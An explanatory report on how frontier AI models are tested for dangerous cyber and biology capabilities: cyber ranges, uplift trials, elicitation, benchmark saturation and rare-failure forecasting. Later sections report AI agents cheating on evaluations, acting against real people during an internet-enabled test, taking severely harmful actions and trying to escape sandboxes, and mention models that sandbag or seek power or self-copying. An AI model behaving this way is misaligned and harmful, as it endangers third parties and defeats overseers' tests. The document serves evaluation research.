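*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range, which has separate zones for corporate, management and research computers. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The model starts on a machine with access to the network but has no login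 details. The testers tell it only its goal, which is to obtain the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research zone. This would give it control of the Windows machines there.

The AI Security Institute announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table gives the completion rates, times and costs.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
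|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault in the testing equipment ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute hadn't seen in its earlier ranges.

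The testers had also misconfigured a router, which let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The model could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside. It still had no login details, but it effectively began as an attacker who already had a foothold.

A break-in has two parts, getting into a network and then moving around inside it, and the error removed much of the first part. The perfect score is therefore strong evidence that the model can move around inside a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that it can get into one. The institute plans to test the two parts separately in the next version.

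Other conditions also made the attack easier. The range had automatic protections but nobody watching for intruders, so the result doesn't show whether the models could have gone unnoticed. The testers had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. Since the models were trying to obtain a login secret, leaving it on might have blocked some of their routes. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real employees. This meant there was less to search through but also fewer ways in, so the effect on the score is unclear.

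OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were also off, so the result measures the bare model rather than the public version. But the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling," since better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' performance.

A range like this can show that a model is able to carry out a complete attack without help, which a set of separate puzzles cannot. But the result is specific to the network tested. GPT-6 Astra completed the institute's hardest range every time and solved none of Irregular's hardest challenges, so a model's score on a designer's hardest test depends as much on the designer as on the model.

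### Trials of uplift

Neither Irregular nor the institute measured how much the models would help a human attacker. Researchers can measure that with an uplift study run as a randomized trial. They recruit people with similar backgrounds and randomly assign some to use the model and the internet, and the others to use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same tasks in the same amount of time, and judges score the results without knowing who had the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more motivated to begin with.

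Biology has the most informative trials, because the main worry there is that a model could enable a novice to work with dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in a physical laboratory from June to August 2025. The 153 participants attempted five tasks, such as growing cells, that together represent the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, so they couldn't pick a favorable measure after seeing the results.

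The main measure was how many people completed the whole workflow. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The models seem to have made no difference, but with so few successes the trial could easily have missed one. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points. The method used to calculate such an interval captures the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that these models turned most novices into competent virologists. It can't rule out that they doubled the small share who completed the workflow, because an increase of seven points would have roughly doubled the internet group's success rate.

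The AI group may have had a modest advantage on individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap of 13.5 percentage points with an interval of about −2 to +28. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that access to AI lowered the chance of success.

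The results are very different for problems solved at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems of this kind, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and the effect is large even at the low end of the confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87).

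A plausible reason for the gap is that a model can supply answers but can't do the physical work of an experiment. If so, a company that reports uplift from a written test alone is likely to overstate what novices could do in a laboratory. The participants may also have used the models badly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that the models working alone often scored higher than the novices they were helping, so people with more practice using the models might have gained more.

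Randomized trials give the most direct evidence about uplift, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in 2026, about half a year after their trial ended, and companies had released stronger models by then. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use substitute tasks. And a trial of novices over one summer provides little evidence about what a trained team could do in a year. For the hacking model, a regulator would want a trial with people who resemble the gang, but such people are hard to recruit.

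### Has the model done its best?

A model may fail a test because it lacks the skill or because the testers did not draw the skill out. The better the capability elicitation, the more plausible the first explanation is, and several results show how much elicitation can change a score.

A model's score depends heavily on how much computing time it gets. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, ran seven models on The Last Ones and a second range with different token budgets. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. Letting the model run for longer takes no special expertise.

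Zero Energy shows even more clearly how much a score can depend on the token limit. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. If the testers had stopped every run at 50 million, the model's success rate would probably have fallen from 100% to below 50%. At 2.5 million, a limit the institute has used for shorter tasks, the model would very likely have scored zero.

The tools a model is given can affect its score as much. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, built a program that turns a model's orders, such as "scan this network," into exact commands. With this program, even small models fully succeeded in five of ten simulated networks, while larger models without it fully succeeded in none. A tester who left the program out would have underestimated what a criminal could do with the large models and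 a similar program.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate is 30% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Which figure is relevant depends on the attacker. A gang that can try again against another company needs to succeed only once, but one that loses access when it sets off an alarm may get only one try. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges "at least once," according to Irregular, and this measure is generally higher than the average success rate across attempts.

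Extra attempts can be very cheap. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a test run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost the institute about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model anyone can download. An attacker could buy about 70 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. The institute also thinks its tests may slightly understate the abilities of the downloadable models, because it hadn't tuned its setup for them.

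Models can fail tests for mundane reasons. In April, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. Because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first, the institute did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. That caution was justified, since a newer version of the model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 tries, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

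A model may also refuse the task, or underperform because it detects that it is being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on every attempt at Zero Energy therefore shows only that it fails with the budget, tools and prompts used in the test. Thesis9 notes that the institute accepts that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. To clear a model, a regulator would need to know that the testers had met the EU Code's standard for elicitation.

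### Does the test measure the right skill?

Even a model's best performance can produce a misleading score if the test measures something other than the intended capability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. For example, a multiple-choice medical exam may measure medical knowledge well but be a poor measure of the ability to treat patients.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They examined each paper's definition of the quality being measured, its choice of tasks, its scoring and its conclusions. Only about half of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what they said it did, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

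Most of these benchmarks did not test dangerous capabilities, so the proportions may differ for those that do. A poorly documented benchmark can still be a good test, but a regulator has no particular reason to trust it if nobody has checked.

Suppose the regulator in the hacking case wants to know whether a model could carry out all the stages of the hospital attack described earlier. If 35 of a benchmark's 40 tasks are about flaws in websites, a high score mainly shows skill with websites. A score can also understate a model's ability. A model that finds every flag but types them in the wrong format would score zero, and the benchmark would then measure how well it follows formatting rules.

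Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, several of which address this problem. They say test designers should define the quality they want to measure, keep unrelated skills out of the score, choose tasks that represent all of that quality, and study the errors models make. The designer of the hospital benchmark would have to list the stages of an attack first and then write enough tasks for each.

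Cheating can make a score wrong even when the tasks are well chosen. For instance, a model might find the flag in a file that the testers forgot to remove, and score a point without exploiting anything. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a summary in its *Updates on AISI's work*. The only reliable remedy is to read what the model did during the test. That takes a long time when a single run fills 73 million tokens, and the institute has since released Transect, a tool that helps people follow an agent's work and find the parts that need a closer look.

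### Perfect scores and leaked answers

Once the best models pass every task in a test, it can no longer distinguish between them, which researchers call saturation. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used hacking benchmark, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI security landscape*. GPT-6 Astra then got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, SecurityWeek reports. If the next model also scores 100%, the benchmark can't show whether it is slightly better than GPT-6 Astra or ten times better.

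Models now saturate these tests very quickly. The Last Ones was too hard for every model until April 2026, and within months GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete it. Models solved Zero Energy the first time it was used for testing, though the institute had expected it to last much longer. The range is still useful because time and cost separate the two Astra models, and the newer one completed it for about 40% of the price. But a rule written in November that relied on models failing Zero Energy would have needed replacing in December.

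A model can score well on a benchmark by recalling answers that it couldn't have worked out. This can happen because benchmark tasks and their solutions often end up on public websites, and companies train models on text from those websites. One way to check is to write new questions of the same kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote about a thousand new problems that imitate a popular public set. Some models' accuracy was as much as 8% lower on these than on the public set, though the most advanced models showed little sign of having memorized answers.

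If a test of dangerous capabilities leaks into a model's training data, the model looks more dangerous than it is, which is at least an error on the cautious side. But a leaked test of safeguards makes a model look safer than it is, because a model that has seen the standard list of forbidden requests may refuse all of them and still answer a new one.

### How much of a score is luck?

A benchmark is a sample of all the tasks that its designer could have written, so another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Suppose the hacking model solves 12 of 40 tasks, a success rate of 30%. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the success rate and n the number of tasks:

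√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40) ≈ 0.072

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 0.142, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 44%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, runs from 18% to 45%.

Both intervals are too wide for some decisions. If a company has promised stronger safeguards once a model's success rate on such tasks passes 20%, the testers can't tell from a result of 30% whether the model has passed that threshold. To narrow the interval to five points on either side, they would need about 320 tasks. They could feasibly build that many short puzzles, but not that many ranges, which take five months each.

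Running the same 40 tasks five times each measures how consistent the model is on those tasks. The repeats don't show how it would do on others, so they aren't equivalent to testing it on 200 different tasks.

The same arithmetic applies to results from the ranges. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, but even at that rate the network would be unsafe. Small samples matter much more when the results are reassuring. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%, which would be high enough for many criminals.

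Comparisons between scores are even less reliable. The newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the older one in 3 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. The gap therefore doesn't prove an improvement, though it's reasonable to suspect one, since the newer version also finished Cooling Tower.

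These intervals account only for sampling error, not for poor elicitation, leaked answers or a misconfigured router, so the real uncertainty is larger.

### Better tests and better reporting

Testers can keep their questions private to prevent leaks, since a model can't have memorized questions that never appeared on the internet. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, so the public has to trust whoever wrote them. Private questions can also leak when testers run a model on its developer's computers, because the questions pass through those computers and only a promise or a contract stops the developer from keeping them.

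Testing models on longer tasks helps with saturation, because task length has no upper limit. The institute estimates the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes human experts. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The length would nearly triple in a year at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second.

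Someone still has to write the longer tasks and pay experts to attempt them. The estimate also depends on elicitation. The February figure, for example, assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The AI Security Institute has since found that raising such limits changes both the measured capability of models and how fast the most advanced ones appear to improve.

Better reporting is easier to achieve than better tests, and it would fix many problems. A score is much more informative when it is reported with the token budget, the tools, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards, a confidence interval, and an explanation of why runs failed. The December account of Zero Energy includes much of this information and discloses the testers' own mistake, so outsiders can judge how much weight to give the 12 successes. The EU Code's requirement to submit sample outputs has a similar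 purpose.

Governments are trying to agree on good testing practice. A network of public institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed its first guidance in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, argues that AI has progressed faster than several of the practices used to manage its risks, partly because risks now appear while a model is still in development. It sets out the technical practices that the institute considers most urgent and invites companies to help develop them.

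The institute doesn't want to make these practices compulsory, but it hopes they could later inform formal technical standards. A standard that specified how hard testers must try and what they must report would also be useful outside Britain, because it would help define the EU's vague phrase "state of the art".

More realistic tests can also endanger people outside the test. In one cyber evaluation, the AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes made before most testing resumed around the start of October: tighter controls on internet access,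 monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how the institute designs them. In a November test, GPT-6.2 Astra attacked Zero Energy without internet access. This was safer for people outside the test, but it gave the model a handicap that a real attacker would not have.

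## Can tests predict what a model will do on tasks and at scales that were not tested?

A safety test of a language model usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use receive billions a day. A score describes only the cases tested, so a regulator who wants to know what will happen after release has to extrapolate from a few queries to very many, from tested tasks to new ones, or from existing models to the next one.

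### Why a clean test can hide a rare failure

Suppose the company from the running example sends its model 10,000 requests for help with a break-in, and the model refuses every one. Its true failure rate could still be 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the test is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

so the test would miss the problem about nine times out of ten. If criminals then send 10 million requests of the same kind, the model should help them about 100 times.

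The clean test does put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in 10,000 requests is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. But a rate just under that limit would produce almost 3,000 failures in 10 million requests. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of requests tested, if none fail, so showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 requests without a failure.

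Part of the problem is that a test of this kind records only whether the model refused. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 999 times and grant it the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small, publicly downloadable models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B appeared equally safe when each gave only its most likely answer, since both answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

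### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to forecast failures that did not appear in testing. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. Two queries that the model refused may have very different elicitation probabilities, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion. Most of the danger usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they forecast how high those probabilities will be in a larger set of queries.

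They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, allows three general shapes for the top end of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the share S of queries with a score above ψ follows a simple rule once ψ is high enough:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

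Here a and b are constants, and a is negative. The researchers estimate both by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, they set S equal to 1/n, which gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Reversing the conversion then gives the elicitation probability Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. The line through those two points has a ≈ −8.0 and b ≈ −22.4. The formula then predicts that the worst query in 10,000 will elicit the behavior about 1 time in 180, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 time in 50. Someone who sampled one answer per query in the original test would probably not have seen the behavior at all.

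The same forecast can also estimate the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance of failure on query i. That chance can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. With 100,000 queries that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of failure, it is about 63%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, meant to get instructions for making it. The researchers used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others as a simulated deployment. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than sampling thousands of answers and finding the share that are harmful. They then compared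 the value forecast for the worst query with the highest value in the simulated deployment.

The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten (a factor of about 250). Underestimating the danger gives a regulator false reassurance, and the bell-curve method underestimated it 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

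Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller and more realistic experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled whole answers and searched them for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The method can also forecast a model's tendencies when no attacker is involved. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a business might use to turn a model into a sales or medical assistant, and then gave the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For questions where the model never gave the bad answer during the test, the forecast of that answer's highest probability in deployment was off by 14 percentage points on average, against 18 for the bell curve. The advantage is small, and a model's choice between two written options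 may not match what it does with real tools.

A regulator could reasonably use such a forecast as a warning. Even an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 50 may be better than treating a clean test as proof that the rate is zero. But the forecast is too rough to show that a model falls just below a numerical limit. The simulated deployments were also at most about a thousand times larger than the tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating a million-fold, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

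### Estimating small probabilities more cheaply

The tail method needs an elicitation probability for each query, and estimating one by brute force can take thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues need fewer answers because they use importance sampling, a standard technique for studying rare events. They make an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

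The researchers build the copy by calculating the average difference between the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it writes makes it more likely to comply with harmful requests. The researchers collect answers from the altered copy and use a second AI model to judge which are harmful. They weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the altered copy would.

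Suppose the altered copy writes harmful answers 1 time in 10, and the original is a thousand times less likely to write each of them. In 500 answers from the copy, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as 0.001 of a failure. The total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original. With 500 answers from the original instead, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no failures. In their experiments, Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

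Estimates that need less computation also make it possible to measure how much the wording of a request matters. Another model, Grok-3, reworded 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each without trying to trick the models being tested. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about 1 in a million, but it was 19% with the most dangerous rewording. An estimate for one phrasing is therefore a poor guide to what a model will do when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

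A forecast based on many phrasings did better. Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of the reworded requests to predict the chance that the worst request in the other 70% would exceed various levels of danger. The predictions were close. But because the split was random, almost every request must have had rewordings on both sides. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle new wording, but it's much weaker evidence about new subjects.

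Importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester who can only send queries can't use it. The judge can make mistakes, and the experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering. A hacking agent may take thousands of actions in one run, and nobody has shown that the estimates stay accurate over that many steps.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) looked at much rarer events, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The method splits a very unlikely event into a chain of more likely ones. For example, a 1 in a billion chance can be split into nine successive chances of 1 in 10. At each stage, the program keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the unwanted output and searches for others near them.

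They found that the best method depends on which errors matter more. Their own method was less biased and usually did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. An older method tended to overestimate, and it could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A regulator worried about a catastrophe might sensibly prefer the older method, but would have to decide how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. The experiments are an early demonstration. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers, and the "failure" was a single chosen word fragment, so the methods are not yet a tool for commercial models.

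### Predicting success on a new task

These forecasts are about new queries of a kind testers have already tried. To predict how a model will do on a different kind of task, testers need to know what the old and new tasks have in common. Zhou and colleagues, whose toy example of four abilities appeared earlier, rate every task by how much of each ability it demands and every model by the level of demand it can meet.

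The system has 18 scales, each running from 0 to "5 or more." Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention, and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to finish it. A separate measure records how hard it is to guess the answer. For example, a puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might rate 4 for working out what other people believe and 0 for arithmetic.

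GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people (average correlation 0.86).

To build a model's profile, the researchers run it on all the questions, then estimate its ability on each scale separately. For level 3 in natural science, for example, they use only questions that demand exactly 3 on that scale and no more than 3 on any other, so that a harder demand elsewhere doesn't cause the failure. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates at each level. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, which is 4.3 for Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science.

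This number is more stable than an ordinary score. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. According to Zhou and colleagues, adding 500 copies of the test's hardest questions would lower that score to below 40%, but Llama's ability would still be 4.3.

The supplement to the version published in *Nature* in 2026 includes a simple formula for predicting success. For each scale, it subtracts the task's demand d from the model's ability a and converts the difference into a probability:

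σ(a − d) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

The formula then averages these probabilities, along with a term for guessing. In the earlier toy example, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) faces demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The four probabilities are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Leaving out guessing, an ordinary average gives 67%, and a geometric average, which gives more weight to low values, gives 52%. Neither figure strongly predicts failure, even though the second ability falls two levels short. Averaging lets the model's surplus ability on the other three demands offset this shortfall, even though the task doesn't need that surplus.

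Zhou and colleagues get better results from a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees. It learns from a particular model's past successes and failures which combinations of demands are hard for that model. They compared it with a language model further trained to predict success from a question's text, and with a second random forest that used numerical summaries of the question's words.

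The table gives two measures, averaged over 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones. The discrimination score is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The calibration error, in brackets, is the typical gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

| What the predictor had to forecast | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Word summaries |
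|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.805 (0.032) |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.740 (0.047) |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.692 (0.121) | 0.480 (0.114) |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the demand ratings were no better than the trained language model's at separating successes from failures, though their probabilities were more accurate. Their advantage over the language model's predictions grew as the questions became less familiar, and regulators care about unfamiliar questions. But the predictions were also less reliable on these, especially for models that reason at length. For OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, the score for separating successes from failures fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

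Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a public summary of the work, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure seems to be GPT-4o's discrimination score of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of predictions that were correct. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the score was 0.83.

### What a profile can explain

A model's ability profile explains a failure by showing which ability fell short. One of the medical questions, about a 58-year-old man, demands level 5 knowledge of applied science and level 4 of natural science, but only level 2 arithmetic. If a model with an ability of 3 in applied science and 5 in everything else gets it wrong, the likely reason is missing medical knowledge. Giving the model a medical reference book might help, but a calculator probably wouldn't.

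Testers should treat this kind of explanation as a hypothesis, because a model may fall short on several scales at once. Questions that need more logic, for example, also tend to need more abstraction. Zhou and colleagues also found that a predictor did fairly well using only the length, unusualness and guessability of each question. It scored 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on unfamiliar benchmarks, more than half of the full system's gain over chance. Good predictions therefore don't prove that a lack of the named ability caused a failure. To check, testers could add the missing medical facts to the question and see whether the model succeeds.

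The profiles are also least informative for the strongest models. Zhou and colleagues had few questions at level 5, so they had to assume that every model's success rate would fall to zero by level 20. When a model still does well at level 5, its estimated ability depends heavily on that assumption. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies similar ratings to 19,535 questions, none of which reaches level 5 on any scale. The ADeLe Team, which built the original system, acknowledges that companies have since released much more powerful models and agents.

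A regulator would need new scales to assess the hacking model, because the current ones cover text questions but not exploiting software or keeping an attack going over many steps. The researchers invite others to add scales, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses how to measure tendencies alongside abilities. Tests can also be made shorter. *Scales++* (2025) uses the demand ratings to choose smaller sets of questions, and Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same profiles from 6,179 questions as from all 16,108.

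### Predicting the next model

Ideally, a regulator would know what a model could do before a company finished training it. One way to predict this is to measure smaller models in the same family and extend the trend. Zhou and colleagues plotted abilities against size for five Llama models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and for four reasoning models based on Qwen. Abilities rose with size in both families, but the gain from the second-largest model to the largest was small for nearly every ability.

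These curves describe only what happens when a model's size changes and its training method stays much the same. Models trained to reason step by step did better than ordinary models at logic and at understanding other minds, even at 7 billion parameters. Extending the curve for ordinary models would not have predicted that improvement.

A related approach, which Ruan and colleagues call observational scaling laws, infers a few underlying abilities from the benchmark scores of many existing models and relates those abilities to the computing power used in training. According to Zhou and colleagues, it can predict a new model's overall score on a benchmark if the analysis already includes that benchmark and other models from the same family. It can't predict which individual questions the model will get right.

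The research group Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks, but into a single index that makes trends easy to follow. The ADeLe Team objects that the index's scale depends on which models and benchmarks are included, and can shift when new ones are added. The team is promoting a rival system, but earlier studies support its point, since they disagreed on whether language models have one, two or three basic abilities. A single index also can't show that a model has become much better at hacking while improving only slightly at everything else.

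Trends can also change speed, as the AI Security Institute found when it revised its estimated doubling time for hacking tasks. Anyone extrapolating from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have wrongly predicted that GPT-6 Astra would fail too.

Some jumps of this kind may come from the way testers count success. Suppose an attack has 32 steps that all have to work, and a model has the same independent chance of completing each one. If that chance is 80%, the model finishes the attack less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 95% it finishes 19% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 72% of the time. Steady progress on single steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in completed attacks. Testers who record the success rate at each step have a better chance of predicting the jump, although this won't help if the model finds a shorter route that nobody included in the test.

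### When users, attackers or tools change

Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their simulated deployment from the same source, but the mix of real users may change after release. For instance, the original customers might trigger a failure once in a million queries, and a new group of users once in 1,000. If the new group sends just 1% of the queries, the overall failure rate becomes about 11 times higher. A forecast made from the original customers' queries could be accurate for them and still badly underestimate the overall rate.

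Real attackers also adapt, unlike the simulated ones in these experiments. A criminal who finds a promising wording can keep using it, and a query that works 1 time in 1,000 has a 95% chance of working at least once in 3,000 tries. The criminal can also learn from each refusal and write a better query. Testers can imitate this by having a program search for the most dangerous wording. But as Jones and colleagues point out, such a search may find failures too rare to occur in practice, or miss real ones because it tried the wrong wordings.

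Giving a model new tools makes these forecasts outdated, as it does any assessment. If the company connects its model to a network scanner, old refusal rates may no longer apply, because the model now receives different inputs and can act on them. The ability profile describes the model without the scanner, so testers would need new tasks that require the scanner.

Jones and colleagues suggest that a company continue forecasting after release, using the elicitation probabilities of real queries to estimate how much longer a deployment can run at low risk. The company could then notice when its users change or a new kind of attack begins to spread. This only works while queries pass through the company's own computers, because it can't see what people ask copies of the model run elsewhere after it publishes the weights or someone steals them.

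## Can a tool explain why a model misbehaves, and whether it will again?

A low rating on some ability can explain why a model fails at a task, but not why it cheats at a task it could do honestly. Suppose an honest customer uses the company's hacking model from the running example to look for flaws in the customer's own network, and the model also breaks into a supplier's network. A regulator would want to know how often this happens, what causes it, and whether the company's proposed fix will stop it.

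### Tests of tendency

Researchers test a model's tendency to misbehave by putting it in a situation where it could deceive someone, cheat or exceed its instructions, and counting how often it does. Anthropic built such a test after four incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during hacking exercises, and describes the test in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

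The model gets a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated internet, but the only way to reach the flag is to attack something outside the task's stated limits. A well-behaved model would report that it can't solve the challenge within the rules. A second AI model, the auditor, simulates the rest of the world and tries to draw out bad behavior. Anthropic then counts the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system.

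Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. With 150 runs, chance alone could move each figure by six to eight percentage points in either direction. The test is strong evidence that Mythos 5 behaves worse in this situation than the two newer models, but the difference between those two is too small to rank them.

The models can rank differently when the setting changes. Another test gave them ordinary programming tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they run. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried in 70% of runs, though it had taken severely harmful actions in only 27% of the hacking runs. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the worst of its production models across all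 these tests, which doesn't fit its own sandbox figure for Sonnet 4.6. A regulator who saw only the sandbox test might think that Mythos 5.1 never oversteps.

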